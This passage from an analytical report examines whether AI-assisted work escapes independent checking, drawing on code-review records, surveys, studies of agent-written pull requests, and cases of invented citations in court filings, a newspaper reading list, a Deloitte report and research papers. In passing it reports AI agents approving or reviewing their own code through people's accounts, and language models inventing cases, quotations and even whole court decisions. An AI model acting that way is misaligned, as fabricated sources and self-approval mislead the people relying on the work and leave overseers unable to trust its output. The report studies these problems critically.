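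An approval record shows which account approved which version of the code, and when. With the right settings, it also shows that the approval came before the merge and applied to the merged version. This is useful because code often changes after approval. Between 28 September and 16 October, GitHub cancelled 106 approvals at Bashi AI because a person or an agent had since changed the code.

The record can't show whether a person made the decision or what that person read. Manji asked the two engineers about their own approvals. The first said that agents read the changes, run the tests and draft the review, and the engineer then checks the findings and decides what to post. The first engineer gave a 3 out of 5 when asked whether they had read and understood every changed line of agents' pull requests, and the second gave a 4. The first said that reapproving a change after an update that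 left its content the same took "close to zero effort".

The same engineer also caught problems that the automated checks had missed. One agent-built change included a test that passed in the official run but failed in three of five runs on the engineer's machine. In two other cases, the engineer approved a change on the condition that someone fix a misleading figure. GitHub has no conditional approvals, so it counted these as full ones, and both changes were merged without the fix. An approval entry can look the same whether it came from a careful check, a nearly effortless click or an AI session acting alone.

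Bashi AI is one small company, the strict period lasted two weeks, and the engineers knew that their manager would read their answers. Still, its history shows that recorded approval can improve much faster than actual scrutiny. Before the team began working under the rule in late September, only 127 of 391 merges had an approval from another account. Enforcement lapsed at times after that, but once it became reliable, every merge into the main version had one. An outsider who saw only that trend would conclude that a second person now checked everything. Part of the improvement in public projects could be similar, with agents commenting or approving through people's accounts, but nobody has measured how common this is.

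The problem will probably grow. Manji notes that in September 2026 GitHub began letting its own AI reviewer submit approvals that count towards the number a project requires. Those approvals at least appear under the AI's name, so anyone who checks can see that they didn't come from a colleague.

### What programmers say about their reviews

Surveys may help, since records contain so little information. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports on a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe. LeadDev, which publishes for engineering managers, conducted the survey, and CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored it.

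In the survey, 82% said that developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before merging it, and 47% said that their organisations rely on AI agents to review code the same agents wrote. Some respondents must have said both, so AI review often seems to supplement human review. But the 82% figure doesn't distinguish review by a colleague from review by the person directing the AI, so it could include respondents from companies where everyone reviews only their own agents' output.

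The respondents also described fairly shallow reviews. Most (58%) said they understand the intent of AI-generated code but not every detail, and 11% said they mostly check that it runs and passes its tests. Only 18% said that reviewers regularly have enough context to judge how a change affects the rest of the system. AI is not the only possible cause, since programmers at Microsoft told Bacchelli and Bird years before agents existed that finding defects takes this kind of understanding. Only 14% of respondents had clear and consistent standards for reviewing AI-generated code, so in most organisations it is also unclear when a colleague should review it at all.

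Some companies have deliberately stopped having a colleague review every change. CodeRabbit's chief executive, Harjot Gill, told Kerner that most of the company's low-risk changes go out without human review. CodeRabbit tracks the defects each engineer introduces, and engineers who release risky changes without asking for a review have to submit their work to a human reviewer until their record improves. Premise 2 holds for those low-risk changes as a matter of company policy, and whether that does harm depends on how well CodeRabbit judges risk.

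Elsewhere, colleagues still review AI-assisted work. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Murphy-Hill, 2026) draws on interviews with 24 people and a survey of 2,590 at a large software company where most staff can use AI. It found that AI-assisted work had increased the burden on reviewers, partly because authors took too little responsibility for what they submitted. In such cases, the code still gets an independent review, but the operator may not have read it properly before submitting it, which makes the reviewer its first careful reader.

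Premise 2 is therefore too strong as a general claim about formal review. By early 2026, people in public projects reviewed agents' changes about as often as they reviewed each other's, and at some companies a colleague still has to approve everything. The evidence supports a narrower claim, that the person who checks the work is more often the operator and less often someone independent.

### Asking colleagues less

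Evidence on informal checks is limited. Researchers mostly ask people whether they talk to colleagues less, and none of the studies here counted the errors found through those conversations, before or after people started using AI.

The most detailed account comes from Anthropic (2025), which makes the AI model Claude. In August 2025, it surveyed 132 of its own engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them. A prominent theme was that employees now asked Claude first when they had questions they used to take to colleagues. One employee estimated that 80–90% of their questions now went to Claude. Another said they relied on their team 80% less, but that the remaining 20% was crucial. A senior engineer was sad that junior staff brought them fewer questions, but said the junior staff got better answers and learned faster.

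About half reported that collaboration with their team hadn't changed. The share of questions that go to Claude can also exaggerate the loss, because the employee who gave the 80–90% estimate was asking far more questions than before. For example, if someone used to ask colleagues 10 questions a week and now asks 40 in total, with 85% going to Claude, colleagues still get 6. The number of questions to colleagues has fallen by 40%, not 85%.

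Anthropic's staff are unusual because they were early users of AI and work for a company that sells it. Their answers weren't anonymous, and the interviewees were the first 53 people to respond, who may have had stronger opinions than the rest. They were also using models from mid-2025. Current models can answer many more of the questions that once needed a colleague, so the shift may have gone further since.

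Weaker evidence from elsewhere points the same way. *AI-Induced Social Erosion* (2026) reports that using language models for work tasks reduced people's intentions to ask colleagues for help. Using the model in a shared workspace, where colleagues could see it, protected against this. That makes sense if review is lost partly because colleagues can't see the conversation with the AI and so can't object to it. The study measured only intentions, though, and people don't always do what they intend. HRreview's *ChatGPT at three is reshaping how work gets done* describes a survey by The Adaptavist Group, a software company, in which 32% of workers said they speak to colleagues less since they began using generative AI. That figure relies on workers' own impressions of how much they used to talk.

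The kind of conversation matters as well as the amount. *How does GenAI change when and how teammates talk to each other?*, a summary of research on software teams in the newsletter Research-Driven Engineering Leadership, reports that routine questions move to AI while people keep asking each other about context and judgment. If so, teams may keep the conversations in which someone is most likely to object to a bad plan, but they lose the routine questions that happen to reveal something, like the one about a colleague's storage system. Neither person can know in advance which questions those will be.

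The study with the strongest design suggests the opposite. *The Impact of Generative AI Adoption on Organizational Networks* reports a randomised field experiment with 316 employees in 42 teams at a European technology services firm. Employees who received an AI tool that drew on the company's own knowledge became more central in the firm's collaboration and knowledge-sharing networks. The paper attributes this to AI making collaboration easier and making its users more valuable sources of knowledge, which gives colleagues more reason to approach them.

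An experiment like this is better evidence of AI's effects than a survey of impressions, and a good reason not to assume that AI isolates people. The result may depend on the tool, since a general chatbot knows nothing about the company and wouldn't make its user a better source of information about it. More contact also doesn't necessarily mean more checking of the AI user's own work, because when a colleague asks an employee for advice, the employee is usually reviewing the colleague's work.

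## Error rates and total errors in AI-assisted software

Premise 3 is that AI output contains enough errors to matter at the new volume. A lower error rate alone does not refute this, because total errors and uncaught errors can both still rise with the amount of work.

In the earlier example of layered checks, work started with 0.2 errors per item, of which 0.032 escaped with a colleague's check and 0.08 without it. If a team makes 50 items a week and colleagues check them, 1.6 errors escape each week. If one operator with agents makes 150 items a week at the same initial error rate and no colleague checks them, 12 errors escape each week.

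| Who makes and checks the work | Items a week | Errors produced | Escaped per item | Escaped in total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Team, colleague checks | 50 | 10 | 0.032 | 1.6 |
| Operator, colleague still checks | 150 | 30 | 0.032 | 4.8 |
| Operator alone | 150 | 30 | 0.08 | 12 |
| Operator alone, AI makes half as many errors per item | 150 | 15 | 0.04 | 6 |

Tripling the output triples the escaped errors, and losing the colleague's review multiplies them by another 2.5. To get back to 1.6 escaped errors a week, the AI would need to make about 7.5 times fewer errors per item than the team's 0.2. If the colleague caught only a third of what the producer missed, as the spreadsheet experiments suggest, 4.5 times fewer would be enough. If only the rate of escaped errors per item matters, and not the weekly total, the AI needs to make 2.5 times fewer errors per item than the team, or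 1.5 times fewer with the weaker colleague.

So if AI and people turn out to make errors at the same rate, that supports premise 3, even though it sounds reassuring.

### Reverts and security weaknesses in agents' changes

*Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) compared 33,596 pull requests by five coding agents with 4,027 by people, all from popular public repositories. One measure was how often projects reverted a change within 90 days of merging it. A revert undoes a change the project had already accepted, so it is a rough sign of an error that was missed before merging.

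| Who wrote the change | Revert rate | Median lines changed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI Codex | 6.1% | 63 |
| Claude Code | 10.5% | 495 |
| Cursor | 11.4% | 96 |
| People | 11.5% | 52 |
| GitHub Copilot | 12.5% | 76 |
| Devin | 14.5% | 61 |

Only Codex and Devin differed reliably from people. Projects reverted Codex's changes about half as often as people's, and Devin's somewhat more often.

Kraishan also searched the added code for patterns that suggest a security weakness, such as a password written into the program. Agents' pull requests were less likely than people's to contain such a pattern (2.9% against 4.6%), and none of the eight types of weakness was reliably more common in agents' code. But a pattern search doesn't show whether an attacker could exploit what it finds, and it misses flaws that depend on context, such as a page that lets one customer see another's invoices.

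On these measures, Kraishan concludes, the "feared debt has not materialized", at least in popular repositories and within 90 days.

Codex's low revert rate is weaker evidence than it looks, because the human changes come from a different mix of projects. All the human changes are from 810 repositories where agents were also active. The five agents together had only 9,750 pull requests in those repositories, but the revert rate for Codex alone was calculated from 17,756, so at least 45% of Codex's pull requests must come from other repositories. The agent-written pull requests appear to be the same ones that Duma and colleagues examined. In the repositories without human changes to compare, people took part in reviewing only about 10% of them, so changes that needed reverting may have gone unnoticed.

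Kraishan's method of detecting reverts adds to the problem. It looks for later commits that touch the pull request's most-changed file and whose messages read like reverts. As Kraishan acknowledges, it misses faults that someone fixed by rewriting the code instead of reverting it. It could presumably also count the reversal of some other change to the same file, in which case busy files would have high revert rates whoever wrote the code.

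Even at face value, Codex's lower revert rate would not offset a large increase in output. Projects revert changes after review, so the rate already reflects the effect of any missed review, and the comparison only needs to account for the growth in output. At the rates in the table, 50 changes by people lead to about 5.8 reverts, and 150 changes by Codex lead to about 9.2. The number of reverts would be equal if Codex produced about 1.9 times as many changes as people.

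### The size of a change

Kraishan warns that the agents are hard to compare because their pull requests differ in size. Claude Code's typical pull request changed over nine times as many lines as a person's. About 9.5% of its pull requests contained a security pattern, roughly twice the human rate, but its pull requests also had far more lines in which one could occur.

Size distorts the measure of later maintenance in the opposite direction. Kraishan counted the later commits to a pull request's most-changed file and divided by the number of lines in the whole pull request. Claude Code had the lowest median, at 0.5 later commits per 100 lines, compared with 5.3 for people. But if a 52-line change and a 495-line change each needed three later commits to their most-changed file, the small one would score 5.8 and the large one 0.6. Much of Claude Code's apparent advantage may therefore come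 from the size of its pull requests.

The worked example has the same weakness because it treats all items as equal. If an operator merges three times as many changes and each is larger than before, the amount of code that somebody should read more than triples.

*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) measured error more directly. It compared how often changes introduced a bug in 2,275 merged pull requests by the same five agents and 2,275 by people, all from popular Python projects. The agents' changes were about as likely as people's to introduce a bug, or less likely, and most of the differences were not statistically significant.

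That agrees with Kraishan's results for most agents. But Mazloomzadeh and colleagues also found that people mainly gave agents repetitive, well-structured tasks. If those tasks are easier than the ones people kept for themselves, similar bug rates could mean that agents did worse than people would have done on the same work. Kraishan raises this problem too. Neither study assigned tasks at random, so their results can't show whether agents did worse.

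### What happened to projects that adopted Cursor

Comparing single changes can't show how errors build up in a project over months. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) followed whole projects after they adopted Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent. The study matched 806 GitHub projects that had added Cursor's settings files with 1,380 similar projects that hadn't, and estimated how much each measure changed after adoption, beyond the change in the matched projects over the same months. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes trends that affect both groups, such as open-source projects becoming less active.

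Many of these projects were close to the case of one person directing AI. The median project had three contributors, and at least a quarter had no more than one.

Projects using Cursor added three to five times as many lines of code in the first month, but the gain was gone after two months. Cursor also had lasting effects on the code. An automatic checker gave 30.3% more warnings about reliability, security and maintainability than it would have without Cursor. The code's complexity score, which estimates how hard code is for a person to follow, was 41.6% higher (the paper's discussion gives 25%).

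When He and colleagues controlled for project size in a second model, adopting Cursor no longer had a significant effect on warnings. Projects with more code had more warnings, so the extra warnings don't mean that Cursor's code was worse line for line. This is the clearest case in these studies of a steady error rate and a growing total, although some warnings are false alarms.

Code complexity was still about 9% higher in projects with Cursor after the same controls. Reviewers will probably catch a smaller share of the errors in a change that is harder to follow, so higher complexity could let more errors escape review even if the error rate doesn't rise. He and colleagues recommend extra scrutiny of AI-written code for this reason. They also point out that complexity scores were designed for code written by people, and may exaggerate the problem where AI writes code that machines can verify.

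The reason the speed gain disappeared is less clear. In the second model, doubling a project's complexity cut the lines added in the following month by 64.5%, and doubling its warnings cut them by 50.3%. But complexity would have had to roughly triple to cancel Cursor's whole effect on speed, and it rose far less than that. He and colleagues think it highly plausible that some programmers also got frustrated and stopped using Cursor. If so, the projects kept the extra code and its warnings after the burst of output ended.

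The matching can't rule out every other explanation, because a team that adopts Cursor may already be planning to work differently. Some of the comparison projects probably used other AI tools as well, which would make Cursor's effect look smaller. But warnings and complexity rose more in projects where the people who edited Cursor's settings made at least 80% of the commits, as one would expect if Cursor caused the increases.

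### Failures after release

None of these measures shows whether users noticed anything. DORA, a research programme at Google, gets closer by asking software professionals what happens after release. Google (2025) defines two rates of escaped errors. The change failure rate is the share of changes that degrade the service and need a fix. The rework rate is the share of releases that are unplanned and made to fix a bug affecting users.

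About 64% of respondents put their change failure rate above 8%. In Google's analysis, people who had adopted AI more fully reported less stable releases than similar people in similar workplaces who had adopted it less. Google's *The ROI of AI-assisted Software Development* (2026) notes that this was AI adoption's second-largest association in the 2025 survey, after the one with people's sense of their own effectiveness.

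The same heavier users of AI also reported better code and faster delivery. Google attributes the combination of better code and more failures to more changes reaching testing, approval and release than those stages can handle. Each change may be no worse than before, but a smaller share of its faults gets caught. Programmers may also be overrating the code they produce with AI, and the failures may be the more reliable sign. The survey can't separate these explanations.

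Google found that unstable releases did no less harm where people had adopted more AI. Instability was still associated with worse products and more burnout. This is evidence against the argument that failures matter less with AI-assisted speed because teams can fix them faster.

The survey offers little evidence about people who direct agents, though. Its measure of adoption combined how much people relied on AI, how much they trusted it, and how readily they turned to it. Most respondents (61%) said they never used AI in agent mode, where it works in the background and may make changes without direct oversight. The answers are also self-reported, and because each person answered only once, they don't show whether AI use came before unstable releases or whether teams with unstable releases turned to AI for help.

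Google expects the instability to fade as organisations learn to handle more code. AI adoption was associated with slower delivery in 2024 and faster delivery in 2025, which gives this view some support. But adoption was associated with more instability in both years.

The 2026 report also includes a calculator that estimates the cost of instability. In its example, a company goes from 50 releases a year to 56 and its change failure rate rises from 5% to 6%, so it has 3.36 failures a year instead of 2.5. At four hours of downtime per failure and $100,000 an hour, the extra failures cost $344,000, a figure that InfoQ (2026) also reports. About a third of the increase would occur even at a 5% failure rate, because there are more releases. Google chose these numbers as an illustration, so they aren't evidence that AI raises the failure rate to 6%.

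The growth in volume can be much larger than in that example. InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026) reports that Spotify changed its testing, monitoring and ability to undo changes after the increase. If the number of changes doubles, the average number of undetected errors per change has to halve to keep the total the same, even if colleagues still review everything.

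### Companies' own measurements

More recent figures come mostly from companies that sell tools to software teams. These companies have an interest in finding problems that their products address, but they can see private code and actual incidents, which the studies of public projects don't cover.

*Key Takeaways from the DORA Report 2025*, by Faros, includes 2026 results from 22,000 developers. Faros, which sells software for measuring engineering teams, reports that AI use was associated with 54% more bugs per developer, up from 9% more in its 2025 results. Developers also merged 16.2% more pull requests, and these were 51.3% larger.

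Whether quality got worse depends on the unit of measurement. If these averages can be combined, bugs per pull request rose by about 33%, while bugs per line of code fell by about 12%, so the same data could be used to criticize AI-written code or to defend it. The 54% figure is probably closer to what matters to users, because they encounter the bugs, not the lines of code.

Faros also reports that incidents per pull request rose by 242.7%. This increase is hard to reconcile with the much smaller rise in bugs, unless the bugs became more serious or companies started recording incidents differently.

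DX, another company that sells measurement tools, reports milder results. It says change failure rates have become more volatile, with many organisations now 3 percentage points above or below an industry benchmark of 4%. A rise from 4% to 7% nearly doubles an organisation's failure rate, but an average would hide it if another organisation's rate fell from 4% to 1%. DX says that AI amplified this volatility but didn't create it. Its 4% benchmark is well below what most of Google's respondents reported, so failure rates from different sources can't safely be compared.

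Figures from CircleCI, which sells a service for building and testing code automatically, suggest that more faulty code is now reaching automated tests. According to an article published by O'Reilly, a technology publisher, the success rate across 28 million automated runs fell to 70.8%, the lowest in five years, while the number of runs rose by 59%. These figures don't directly measure errors that escape into released software, because a failed run means that a machine found a problem before release. The lower success rate may not mean that code got worse, since an agent can try something, see it fail and fix it within minutes.

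### Whether newer models change the result

The four main studies differ in what they count and in how much checking the code had already gone through.

| Study | What counts as an error | Compared with | Checks before the count | Period |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kraishan | Reverts; patterns of security weakness | People's pull requests | Project had merged the change (reverts); some code not merged (security) | December 2024 to July 2025 |
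| Mazloomzadeh and colleagues | Changes that introduced a bug | People's merged pull requests | Project had merged the change | Up to November 2025 |
| He and colleagues | Automatic warnings; complexity | Similar projects without Cursor | Whatever each project required | January 2024 to August 2025 |
| Google | Failed changes and unplanned fixes, as reported by staff | People who had adopted AI less | Whatever each employer required | 2025 survey |

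Code can be merged without a person reading it, and most agent-written pull requests in Kraishan's data had no recorded human review. The similar revert rates are therefore somewhat encouraging for AI, because agents' code may have done as well as people's with less help from reviewers. The similar rates could also mean that review wasn't catching much in either group.

Premise 3 holds for software written with the models of 2025. Agents and people left errors at broadly similar, substantial rates, and total output grew. No result shows an improvement nearly large enough to offset three times the output and the loss of a colleague's check.

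Current models are far stronger than the 2025 models and probably make fewer errors on the same task. The error rate may have fallen by a factor of 4.5 or even 7.5, and none of the four studies could have detected it. But in 2025 people mostly gave agents simple, well-defined work, and they will hand over harder work as agents improve. Harder work has more places to go wrong, so the number of errors per change could stay level even as the models get much better.

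The required improvement also grows with output. At ten times a team's output, an operator working alone would need an AI that makes 25 times fewer errors per item than the team did, or 15 times fewer if the colleague caught only a third of the errors the producer missed. Better models lower the error rate, but they also make it easier to produce more, which increases the improvement required.

The operator's expertise also matters, because one person who replaces a team has to do the work of several specialists. The O'Reilly article describes a Harvard Business School study of 78 people who used AI for tasks outside their own field. They planned as well as specialists did, but those whose skills were furthest from the task did 13% worse when carrying it out. The pull request comparisons don't isolate this effect because they compare code by author and don't record whether the operator knew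 the subject.

Some of the additional errors will also be in work that nobody would have done before. According to the same article, Anthropic's staff said that 27% of their AI-assisted work would not have happened otherwise, including some prototypes and documentation. A bug in a prototype does almost no harm if someone throws the prototype away a week later, but it becomes an escaped error if the prototype works well enough that people start to rely on it.

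## Errors in court filings, journalism and research papers

Most work outside software has no automatic tests. A program that calls a nonexistent function will usually fail its first test, but a legal brief that cites a nonexistent case looks like any other brief until somebody tries to find the case. Premise 3 is therefore harder to assess outside software, because an error enters the statistics only if a person looked for it.

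The best-documented errors are invented citations, which refer to cases, books or papers that don't exist. Language models sometimes produce them because they can write text in the form of a reference without having a source for it. People call this hallucination. Invented citations are unusually easy to count because the only question is whether the source exists.

### Court decisions on invented citations

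Damien Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* is a public database of court decisions about AI-generated falsehoods in legal filings. It had reached 2,334 cases by late November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). Charlotin, who teaches legal data analysis in Paris, started it in 2025 to find out whether hallucinations were a problem. He has concluded they are not a major one: "I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered."

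Charlotin's database covers decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material, plus some in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. He can count a fake citation only if someone notices it, a judge writes about it, and he finds the decision. He therefore misses cases where the lawyer quietly withdrew the brief, the judge ignored the citation, or nobody looked it up. Coverage is better for the United States, where court records are easier to get.

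The number of new cases fell during 2026, from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. Charlotin had logged only 117 for the fourth quarter when Robert's article appeared, though he will probably find more from those weeks. Charlotin mostly credits better AI models and tools for the fall. Meanwhile, lawyers were using AI more. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a survey in which 96% of summer associates (law students working at firms) used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. If use rose while cases fell, the rate of detected fake citations per AI-assisted filing must have fallen faster than the number of cases. Judges may also have stopped writing about fake citations because they no longer find them surprising, which would lower the count even if filings had not improved.

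### How fake cases got past lawyers

Individual rulings show more about how checking fails. In *Mata v. Avianca*, the 2023 New York case that made the problem famous, a lawyer used ChatGPT to research a brief, and it supplied at least six decisions that did not exist. A colleague signed the brief without looking up any of the cases, according to the judge's opinion. The colleague was formally responsible for the filing, but the airline's lawyers were the first to try to find the cases. When they couldn't, the two lawyers stood by the brief and submitted copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also written. The judge fined them and their firm $5,000.

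A 2025 California appeal, *Noland v. Land of the Free*, is closer to one person directing AI. According to the court's opinion, a lawyer wrote his own drafts, had ChatGPT improve them, ran the results through other AI systems to check for errors, and filed the final briefs without reading them. ChatGPT had added quotations that the cited cases did not contain. Neither the other AI systems nor the opposing lawyers caught them, and the court found the problem itself. 404 Media's *18 Lawyers Caught Using AI Explain Why They Did It* describes the resulting $10,000 fine, a record for the state at the time.

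Lawyers in other cases blamed assistants, illness, family emergencies and their IT, according to 404 Media. They were addressing judges who could punish them, so they may have left out less flattering reasons. But in several of the accounts, the lawyer had signed someone else's work without checking it.

These cases show that a fake citation can get past a colleague who signs without reading, several AI systems, and an opponent. How often this happens can't be determined from them, because nobody has counted the briefs in which a colleague found a fake case and deleted it before filing.

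### Are solo lawyers overrepresented?

If missing colleagues cause these errors, lawyers who work alone should be responsible for more than their share. But UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) counted 1,058 American cases at the start of June, and about 60% came from people representing themselves. In *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, Lee (2026) provisionally attributes 64% of entries to people representing themselves and 18% to lawyers, but warns that the figures don't establish who makes errors at a higher rate. People who represent themselves usually had no colleague checking their work in the first place, although some might once have hired a lawyer who would have rejected a bad argument.

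Riana Pfefferkorn's *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* covers only lawyers. She took 114 American cases from June 2023 to October 2025 in Charlotin's database and looked up the 129 firms and government offices involved. Half were solo practices, and another 40% were firms of 2 to 25 lawyers.

The American Bar Foundation's *The 2005 Lawyer Statistical Report* found that 48.6% of American lawyers in private practice were solo, so solo lawyers are hardly overrepresented here. This makes the evidence that colleagues matter weaker than it sounds.

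But many lawyers in private practice draft wills or contracts and rarely go to court, so lawyers who litigate are a better comparison. The last three rows of the table come from the *Civil Rules Survey* by the Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the US federal courts, which surveyed lawyers from civil cases that closed in late 2008. The row for all federal civil lawyers is an average of the survey's groups, weighted by group size. Government and in-house lawyers make up most of what the rows leave out.

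| Group | Solo | Small firm | Larger firm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Firms in AI citation cases, 2023–2025 | 50% | 40% | 9% |
| All US lawyers in private practice, 2005 | 49% | 25% | 26% |
| Lawyers in federal civil cases, 2008 | 15% | 45% | 30% |
| Those mainly representing plaintiffs | 33% | 59% | 5% |
| Those mainly representing defendants | 2% | 34% | 47% |

A small firm has 2 to 25 lawyers, except in the 2005 row, where the limit is 20.

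Solo practices appear in the AI cases more than three times as often as in the federal survey. Part of this gap arises because plaintiffs' lawyers, who are more often solo, filed 56% of the tainted documents. But even if they had filed all of them, the share of solo practices expected from the survey would be about 33%, not 50%.

So solo lawyers are probably overrepresented compared with their share of federal civil litigators. This is much less certain for litigators as a whole. The survey left out criminal and bankruptcy cases, as well as state courts, where about a third of the American cases in Charlotin's database arose. Solo lawyers may do more of that work. The survey is also old, and more recent figures cover only parts of the country. The State Bar of California's *Where Do California Attorneys Work?* (2019) reports that 21% of active lawyers were solo and 37% worked in law firms,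 which makes solos about 36% of the two groups. These figures include lawyers who never go to court.

Any overrepresentation of solo lawyers could also have causes other than a lack of colleagues to review their work. Half of the cases that named an AI tool involved ChatGPT, and a lawyer who can't afford a good legal database has more reason to use ChatGPT for research. The lawyers in *Mata* blamed their firm's limited database subscription. Pfefferkorn also points to heavy caseloads and too little support staff. Large firms may also be able to afford to settle the matter before a judge writes about it.

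Solo lawyers had no partners to review their briefs even before AI arrived. If they do file more fake citations, this may show what happens when nobody else checks for AI errors, but it isn't evidence that AI took the checking away. Nearly half of the firms in Pfefferkorn's sample had at least two lawyers. A colleague in those firms could have looked up the cases, but either nobody did or they missed the problem.

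### A reading list with ten invented books

On 18 May 2025, the Chicago Sun-Times printed a summer reading list of 15 books, ten of which did not exist. The list credited real novelists with invented titles, such as *Tidewater Dreams* by Isabel Allende and *The Last Algorithm* by Andy Weir, and gave each a plausible plot. The Philadelphia Inquirer ran the same list.

Marco Buscaglia, a freelance writer, had produced it for King Features, a Hearst-owned company that sells ready-made material to newspapers. He wrote much of the summer supplement it appeared in. Buscaglia told 404 Media that he sometimes used AI for background and always checked the material, but hadn't this time. He took full responsibility.

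King Features had a policy against using AI to create content and said that Buscaglia had not disclosed his use of it. The policy relied on writers to obey it and could not detect violations. Victor Lim of Chicago Public Media, which owns the Sun-Times, said that it had never given such supplements an editorial review because they came from a newspaper publisher, and that it had wrongly assumed there would be an editorial process. Melissa Bell, Chicago Public Media's chief executive, confirmed that the editorial team had not reviewed the supplement before publication. The newspaper also did not tell readers that an outside company had made it.

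Each organisation could therefore believe that someone else had checked the list. This resembles the social loafing in the experiments on pairs, except that nobody had to reduce their effort, because the Sun-Times had never reviewed such content, even before AI. Skipping the review was fairly safe when a writer had to find 15 books to describe them, but not once a writer could get the descriptions from AI without finding any books.

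Readers noticed the error within days. Almost anyone who follows fiction could have found it by searching for one or two titles, so one editor spending ten minutes on the page would probably have caught it. By Lim's account, the newspaper would not have reviewed the supplement even if it had not lost about a fifth of its staff to buyouts that spring.

### A consultancy report with a paying client

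A client that pays for a report can miss errors in it, just as a newspaper that buys a supplement can. In July 2025, the Australian employment department published a review of the computer system that applies penalties to people on welfare. The department had commissioned the review from the consultancy Deloitte for about A$440,000. The review cited academic works that didn't exist and attributed a passage to a court judgment that did not contain it.

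Christopher Rudge, a legal academic at the University of Sydney, found the errors after the department had accepted and published the report. He became suspicious because it credited a colleague, a professor of constitutional law, with a book that he had never heard of and that lay outside her field. Anyone at Deloitte or in the department who knew her work as he did could have raised the same doubt months earlier, without setting out to check anything.

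Deloitte issued a corrected version that disclosed the use of a GPT-4o system, and repaid the last instalment of its fee. The department said the recommendations had not changed. That may be true, but the corrected references don't show whether the consultants had read the real works they cited.

*A major KPMG report on AI was found to be chock-full of...* (Hale, 2026) describes a later case of AI hallucinations at another large consultancy. It is less useful for tracing how the checking failed, but it suggests that the publicity around Deloitte's report did not change the whole industry's habits.

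### Invented references in research

Court decisions and newspaper scandals reveal only the errors that somebody caught. Researchers can audit a whole body of work, whether or not anyone has complained about it, to measure how common errors are.

*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) reports an audit of 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from four large collections. References to nonexistent works rose sharply after researchers adopted language models, and a conservative estimate is that 146,932 references were hallucinated in 2025 alone. That is about one in 755 of all the references audited, and the share for 2025 must be higher because the audit also covers earlier years.

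This is about 60 times the number of cases in Charlotin's database. The two totals count different things, since one court case can involve many citations, but the gap also reflects a difference in scrutiny. A lawyer's opponent benefits from finding a fake citation, while most references in a research paper have no reader with that incentive.

Yin found that journals and the moderators of preprint servers, which publish papers before peer review, catch only a fraction of invented references. In January 2026 GPTZero, a company that sells AI detection, reported at least 100 invented citations in about 50 of the 4,841 papers (about 1%) accepted by NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Several reviewers had already read each paper. The conference's organisers replied that a wrong reference doesn't necessarily invalidate a paper. This is true, because an author may add a fake reference to a background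 paragraph and still run the experiments correctly. But reviewers who didn't notice that a source didn't exist can't have checked whether it supported the claim.

Yin also found more invented references among small and early-career teams of authors. This is consistent with co-authors catching each other's mistakes, but as with the figures on solo lawyers, there are other possible explanations. Small teams may use AI more because they have fewer people to do the work, and less experienced researchers are less likely to recognise a reference as odd. To separate these explanations, a study would need to compare teams of different sizes that work in the same field, have similar experience and use AI equally.

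### More papers than moderators can read

Moderators at arXiv, the main preprint server for physics, mathematics and computer science, decide whether a paper is suitable to post but don't check whether it is correct. In *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (2026), arXiv announced that from 1 October 2026 each person could submit only two papers a month. Monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September, and moderators were seeing more "thin papers of narrow scope". At five minutes per paper, moderating September's submissions would take about 3,400 hours.

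The limit, which arXiv called a stopgap, restricts how much of the moderators' time each person can take up but adds no checks. Submissions still rose, to 42,152 in October, according to Times Higher Education (2026). Perhaps most of the growth comes from more people each submitting one or two papers, in which case a limit per person can't do much about it. The limit does restrict an operator who produces a paper every few days, but it also restricts a careful researcher who happens to finish three papers in the same month.

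Five days later, OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. In *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts over a sign error (Retraction Watch, 2026).

Three of the 722 manuscripts (0.4%) were withdrawn, but that figure covers only the errors found first and is not an error rate, since nobody could have read all the manuscripts in a day. According to the Xena Project (2026), about 45% of the manuscripts came with proof code that a computer can check, which leaves roughly 400 without it. If a specialist needed two days to read each of those properly, reading them all would take one person 800 working days, or more than three years. The model produced important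 mathematics, and OpenAI deserves credit for the quick withdrawals. But the mathematicians best able to read the remaining manuscripts had no part in deciding how many to release.

### Judges, opponents and readers as checkers

In all these fields, people outside the organisation that produced the work end up doing checks that colleagues could have done before release. Judges and their clerks look up citations, readers search for book titles, and academics go through a consultancy's footnotes. Some judges resent this, and Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reports complaints that fake citations distract from the merits of cases.

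Courts have started to expect lawyers to help catch fake citations in the other side's filings. Currier, who collects ethics news on a blog, quotes an article saying that courts have admonished lawyers for missing them. In at least two cases, judges refused to award fees or other relief to lawyers who had failed to point out such errors. The court in *Noland* likewise declined to award the opponents their costs. A client may therefore pay a lawyer to check the other side's citations, and lose money if the lawyer misses a fake one.

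Outsiders can check work more independently than colleagues can. An opposing lawyer's check is far more independent than that of a nurse who has just heard what the dose should be, because the lawyer has not discussed the argument with its author and has every reason to want it to be wrong. This only helps if the lawyer looks at the sources. Currier also quotes an ABA Journal article from June 2026 about a Mississippi judge who removed the lawyers on both sides of a fee dispute because both sides had filed briefs with AI-generated mistakes.

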